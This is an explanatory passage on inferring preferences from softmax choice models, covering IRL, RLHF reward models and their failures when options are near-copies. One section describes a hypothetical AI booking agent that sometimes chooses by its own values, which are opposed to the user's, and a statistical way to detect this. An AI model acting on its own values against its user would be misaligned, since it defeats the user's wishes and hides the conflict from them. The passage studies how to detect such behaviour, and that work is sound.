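Response times can separate explanations that predict the same choices. In the drift diffusion model described earlier, with drift rate d, threshold h and noise variance s², the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2hd/s², and the average decision time is (h/d) × tanh(hd/s²). If s and d are 1 and h is 0.5, a person chooses the better option 73 percent of the time and takes 0.23 seconds on average, excluding the time needed to see the options and respond. If a larger gap in perceived utility doubles d while less caution halves h, the rate is still 73 percent but the average decision takes a quarter of the time, so an analyst who had only the choices would miss the change.

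Gaze can show which options a person is weighing, but it isn't fully independent of the choice, because people tend to look last at the option they are about to choose. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* addresses this by using where people look first. Participants were more likely to look first at a valuable option, even after accounting for which option they chose. Early gaze is therefore a better independent measure of what people are weighing than total looking time.

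Reported confidence may also help, particularly in tasks with a right answer. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that when people earn a fixed payment for picking the better option, their confidence can provide information about how hard the choice was that the randomness of their answers can't. In ordinary choices, people also care how much better one option is, which makes their confidence harder to interpret.

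Choices from other sets of options are often the easiest check, because they need no extra equipment. A charity could ask one group of people to rate how worthwhile three appeals seem, then email each appeal to a different random group. Suppose appeals rated 4 and 6 get response rates of 10 and 20 percent. The log-odds of a response rise by 0.41 per point, so the third appeal, rated 8, should get 36 percent. If it gets 12 percent, the charity can't explain the gap by assuming that the appeal seemed less worthwhile, because it already has the ratings. It would have to check whether fewer people opened that email, or whether the ratings measure something other than the wish to give.

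## Inferring what people want from softmax models of their behaviour

Softmax turns utilities into choice probabilities, but researchers can also use it in reverse, to infer from people's choices what they want. Suppose someone takes route A to work on 75 of 100 mornings and route B on the other 25. If β is 1, these choices are most probable when A's utility exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Machine learning researchers usually call such utilities rewards. They call the assumption that people choose by softmax over rewards Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in statistical mechanics.

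Mistakes in the model matter more when it is used to infer what people want than when it is used to predict what they do. A forecaster with the wrong utilities may still predict well as long as the options stay the same, but a robot or chatbot that maximises the wrong rewards will do things people don't want.

### From choices to rewards

An observer starts with some guesses about what a person wants and updates them by Bayes' rule:

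P(rewards given choices) ∝ P(choices given rewards) × P(rewards).

Softmax supplies the first factor on the right. Suppose a pedestrian is heading for either a café or a library, and both seem equally likely at first. At each junction, the turn towards the true goal has a utility 1 higher than the other turn, and β is 1. After one turn towards the café, the odds that it is the goal are 2.7 to 1, and after three they are 20 to 1. A turn towards the library then lowers the odds to 7.4 to 1. An observer who assumed that people never make mistakes would have ruled out the café after that last turn.

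Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to long sequences of actions, where the utility of each action includes the rewards a person can expect afterwards. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) traces the field to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, which implicitly assumed that people act optimally. Later versions allowed for mistakes, usually by assuming softmax choice.

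AI developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers look for rewards that make those judgments probable under the Bradley-Terry model. This model is the two-option softmax formula with rewards as utilities and β set to 1.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, developers often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If people rank several replies, developers can treat the ranking as a series of softmax choices, in which a person picks the best reply, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls such models "pervasive" in the later stages of training language models.

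Pitis notes that comparisons between two replies can't test whether the odds between two options stay constant when other options are added (IIA). The condition starts to matter when people choose from larger sets, and a person moving through a room or a city has an enormous number of possible routes.

### One route on the left, three on the right

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem of near-identical options into research on reward learning. The researchers showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to pick a route around it. In the control condition, there were two mirror-image routes, one going left and the other right. A third, longer route went through the obstacle, to catch people who hadn't read the instructions. In the experimental condition, the researchers added two more routes on the right, with the same length, colour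 and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

They recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed the attention check. Each person saw only one of the two conditions, and 37 saw the extra routes:

| | Share choosing left |
|---|---|
| One good route on each side | 47.5% |
| Two similar routes added on the right | 41% |
| Softmax prediction with the added routes | 23% |
| Prediction of the similarity-aware model | 47.5% |

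The softmax prediction follows from the control condition, where the odds of left against right were 0.475 to 0.525. If each right route has a value of 1, the left route has a value of 0.905. With three right routes, the left route's share should be 0.905/3.905, or 23 percent.

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides each route's softmax weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are. LESS adapts the attribute rule to options that are similar to different degrees. The three right routes count as close copies, so each gets a third of its usual weight and the left route keeps its 47.5 percent.

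The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treated the 47.5 percent as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value for softmax to about 0.08. LESS also failed to predict that people would favour one of the three right routes over the other two. Still, the result is what one would expect from the red and blue bus example, and the softmax prediction was much further off than the LESS prediction.

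The same mistake distorts what an observer infers. Suppose a robot sees only the second condition and assumes softmax with a β of 1. The 59 percent of people who went right are spread over three routes, an average of just under 20 percent each, so the robot infers that the left route is worth ln(0.41/0.197), or about 0.73, more than each right route. It would then expect 68 percent of people to go left if only one route on each side were available, but slightly fewer than half did in the control condition.

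A related error affects how much an observer learns from a single choice. Suppose a robot is deciding whether someone is indifferent between the sides or values one side 2 units more than the other. There is one left route and there are three right ones. Under softmax, someone who prefers left is 2.8 times as likely to take the left route as someone who is indifferent, but someone who prefers right is only 1.3 times as likely to take a particular right route. The robot would therefore learn much more from seeing someone take the left route, although the two preferences are equally strong. With the LESS weights, the ratio is about 1.8 in both cases.

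Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. A robot can't consider every possible movement, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with samples of up to 100 movements, the robot's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under softmax. With 300 or more, the difference disappeared. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax gave more consistent conclusions. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these results can't show which model was more accurate.

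### How near-copies can reward the wrong reply

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that the same assumption can lead RLHF to reward replies that people don't prefer. In their example, the possible replies are "dog", "cat" and "feline", and the last two mean the same thing. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer either "cat" or "feline" to "dog", and 40 percent prefer "dog". If everyone picks one of the three replies and the 60 percent split evenly between "cat" and "feline", "dog" gets 40 percent and the other two get 30 percent each. A softmax model fitted to these choices gives "dog" a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each of the others. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward would say "dog", although most people would rather hear "cat".

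Xu and colleagues say that the problem is not pronounced when people compare replies in pairs. In this example, "cat" would beat "dog" 60 to 40, and its reward would be higher by 0.41. They suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs. This works if people rank all three replies, because the cat lovers put both cat replies above "dog", so "cat" still beats "dog" 60 to 40. But if the developers know only each person's first choice and count it as a win over both other replies, "dog" beats "cat" 40 to 30, and the fitted reward is as wrong as before.

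Pairwise comparisons can also mislead when people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply B to reply R, but 90 percent prefer R to a third reply, G, and only 55 percent prefer B to G. If people compare each pair equally often, R wins more comparisons than B, so the Bradley-Terry model gives R the highest reward. Without G, it would have given B the highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in simulations. With two replies, RLHF almost always produced the majority's favourite, but adding a third made it switch almost entirely to the other one. The paper's alternative, a voting rule that depends on which replies win majorities, kept the original favourite. The reversal violates the condition that a group's preference between two options shouldn't depend on a third. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, as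 Luce's is, but the two are different.

### Learning which replies appeal to the same people

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with a probit model whose noise can be correlated between options, and proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the correlations. For example, if three replies are equally popular on average, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not two of them are near-copies. Having people pick the best of all three does reveal the correlations, because if two are near-copies, the other reply gets about half the choices instead of a third.

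In the test, each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. In simulated data with strong correlations and equally popular items, softmax was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the probit trained on choices among three items was right 79 percent of the time. The probit's advantage nearly vanished with real preferences, where some items are more popular than others and softmax can capture the difference. On one set of sushi rankings, softmax was right 66 percent of the time and the probit 68 percent. For jokes and films, the two models were within about a percentage point of each other.

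Correlations matter more when choosing a set of options to offer. Under the softmax model, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and regular tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. Under the probit model, it was regular tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion but tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna, so more people could get their favourite from the probit menu.

### Sensitivity that varies with the situation

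An observer who assumes the same β in every situation will mistake noisier choices for smaller differences in reward, as in the example of the clear and vague requests. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed letting β depend on the situation. The probability of a sequence of actions then depends on β times the reward in each situation. If both are weighted sums of the same features, such as visibility and traffic, an observer can't tell from one person's behaviour which sum is β and which is the reward. Lerner therefore suggested studying several people with the same goal, since whatever they have in common should be the reward. But this wouldn't work either if β could vary freely between situations, because doubling the reward in one situation and halving everyone's β there would leave the product unchanged. Lerner planned tests with data from a cooking game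 but didn't carry them out.

Sensitivity can also differ between kinds of feedback. People may be more consistent when they compare two robot movements than when they demonstrate one themselves. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, instead of using a default value, improved the inferred rewards in simulations and in a study with people.

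*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning. A newcomer to a city may take a slow road because they believe it is fast, and a lower β doesn't describe that mistake. The paper instead assumes that people who are still learning choose by softmax over their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true rewards over time.

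### Separating an AI system's values from its user's

Violations of constant odds can also be useful. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI system that makes choices for a person, such as which flight to book. With probability α, it chooses as the person would, by Luce's rule with the person's values h. Otherwise it chooses by Luce's rule with values g of its own:

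p(a, A) = α × h(a)/Σ h(b) + (1 − α) × g(a)/Σ g(b), with both sums over every b in A.

Suleymanov proves that the system's choices keep constant odds only if α is 0 or 1, or if h and g are proportional. So if the odds vary, the system's values differ from the person's, and it sometimes follows its own.

In Suleymanov's example there are three options, which could be a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive flight:

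| | Cheap, mid-priced, expensive | Cheap, mid-priced only |
|---|---|---|
| Person's choices | 50%, 33%, 17% | 60%, 40% |
| AI system's choices | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 53% |
| AI system's own rule (inferred) | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 67% |

With three flights, the system seems indifferent. When the expensive flight is unavailable, the odds between the other two shift towards the mid-priced one, which reveals the second set of values. The size of the shift gives α. Write S for the set of three flights, T for the set of two, and x and y for the cheap and mid-priced flights. Then

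α = Δ/Φ,

where Δ = p(x, S)p(y, T) − p(y, S)p(x, T) for the system's own choices. Φ is the sum of two similar differences, one using the system's choices from S with the person's from T, and the other the reverse. Here Δ is 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, so α is 0.5. Subtracting the person's half from the system's choices leaves the last row of the table. The system's own values rank the flights in exactly the opposite order from the person's.

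Suleymanov shows that if only the system's choices are available, four or more options are generally enough to recover both sets of values, but not to tell which set belongs to whom. An analyst could tell how much the person and the system disagree, but not whether the system follows the person 30 or 70 percent of the time. If the system always chooses as the person does, the analyst can't tell, even with data on both their choices, whether it shares the person's values or merely complies with them.

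The method depends on the system following Luce's rule whenever it acts on its own values. If it treats two similar flights as one option, its odds will change, and an analyst could mistake that change for a conflict of values. When the person's choices are also available, they allow a partial check, because Δ/Φ must be the same for every pair of options and every pair of sets where it can be calculated. Measuring a shift as small as the one in the example, from 50 to 47 percent, could take thousands of choices, which is more practical with software than with people.

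### Mistakes that are not noise

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that people's departures from the best choice are often systematic, as with loss aversion and framing effects, so adding random noise to a rational chooser doesn't describe them. Many everyday problems are also too complex for anyone to solve optimally.

Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer who assumes softmax over all three options might conclude that the person enjoys sitting in taxis, because the observer treats the bicycle as rejected when it was never in the person's consideration set. Cundy and Filan also simulated a taxi driver who plans trips around familiar places. The standard method did worse with more data, because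 it assigned less and less probability to the true rewards.

They also tested a model with familiar destinations on an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The task was to tell a player's target from another article at the same distance. Adding about 150 well-known pages that players might head for first raised accuracy modestly, from 62 to 66 percent. An earlier method using hand-picked features of the articles did better.

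One response to systematic mistakes is to include the known biases in the model, but the list may be incomplete. Another is to learn people's biases together with their rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that choices can't separate biases from rewards without further assumptions, even if the observer favours simpler explanations. In a softmax model, for example, a person with a β of 1 who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 makes the same choices as one with a β of −1 who values tea at −1 and coffee at 0. The second person tends to pick what they like less. We would reject that description of a tea drinker, but for reasons that come from outside the choice data.

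Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that a single number can't represent everything people value. Someone torn between a career and caring for a parent may have no fixed rate at which one makes up for the other, and may form a preference only by thinking about the reasons for each. A softmax model could still predict what such people do on average, but it is much less clear that an AI system should treat the fitted number as a measure of what is good for them.

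### The case for keeping softmax

Softmax is easy to fit, and a single formula can cover demonstrations, comparisons and rankings. It can also recover how strongly people prefer one option to another. A single judgment that A is better than B doesn't show by how much, but if people choose A over B 90 percent of the time and C over D 60 percent of the time, the fitted gaps in utility are 2.2 and 0.4. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that reward models tend to give similar replies similar scores, so comparisons of one reply also provide information about others like it. Richer models need extra data, so they have to improve on softmax by enough to justify collecting it, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' probit barely improved on it for real preferences.

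That defence is strongest when the options are about equally distinct, or when people compare them in pairs. It also requires that people noticed the options and understood them about equally well. Otherwise, differences in attention or in β will look like differences in reward.

A softmax model with one set of rewards works best when people want similar things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when they don't, the fitted reward can act as a hidden rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's. Suppose 60 percent of people slightly prefer short replies and choose them 60 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent strongly prefer long replies and choose them 98 percent of the time. Short replies then win only 37 percent of comparisons, so the model favours long ones. That may be fair if the second group really cares more, but the same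 figures could also arise if the first group answered carelessly.

Developers can instead estimate separate rewards for different types of people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify these types, and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single system can infer a new person's rewards from a few of their comparisons.

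The harm done by errors in the fitted rewards also depends on how developers use them. Someone choosing between two ordinary drafts only needs to know which is better, and small errors will rarely change that. Training a chatbot to maximise the fitted reward is riskier because it favours replies whose fitted rewards are too high, including kinds of reply that nobody compared.
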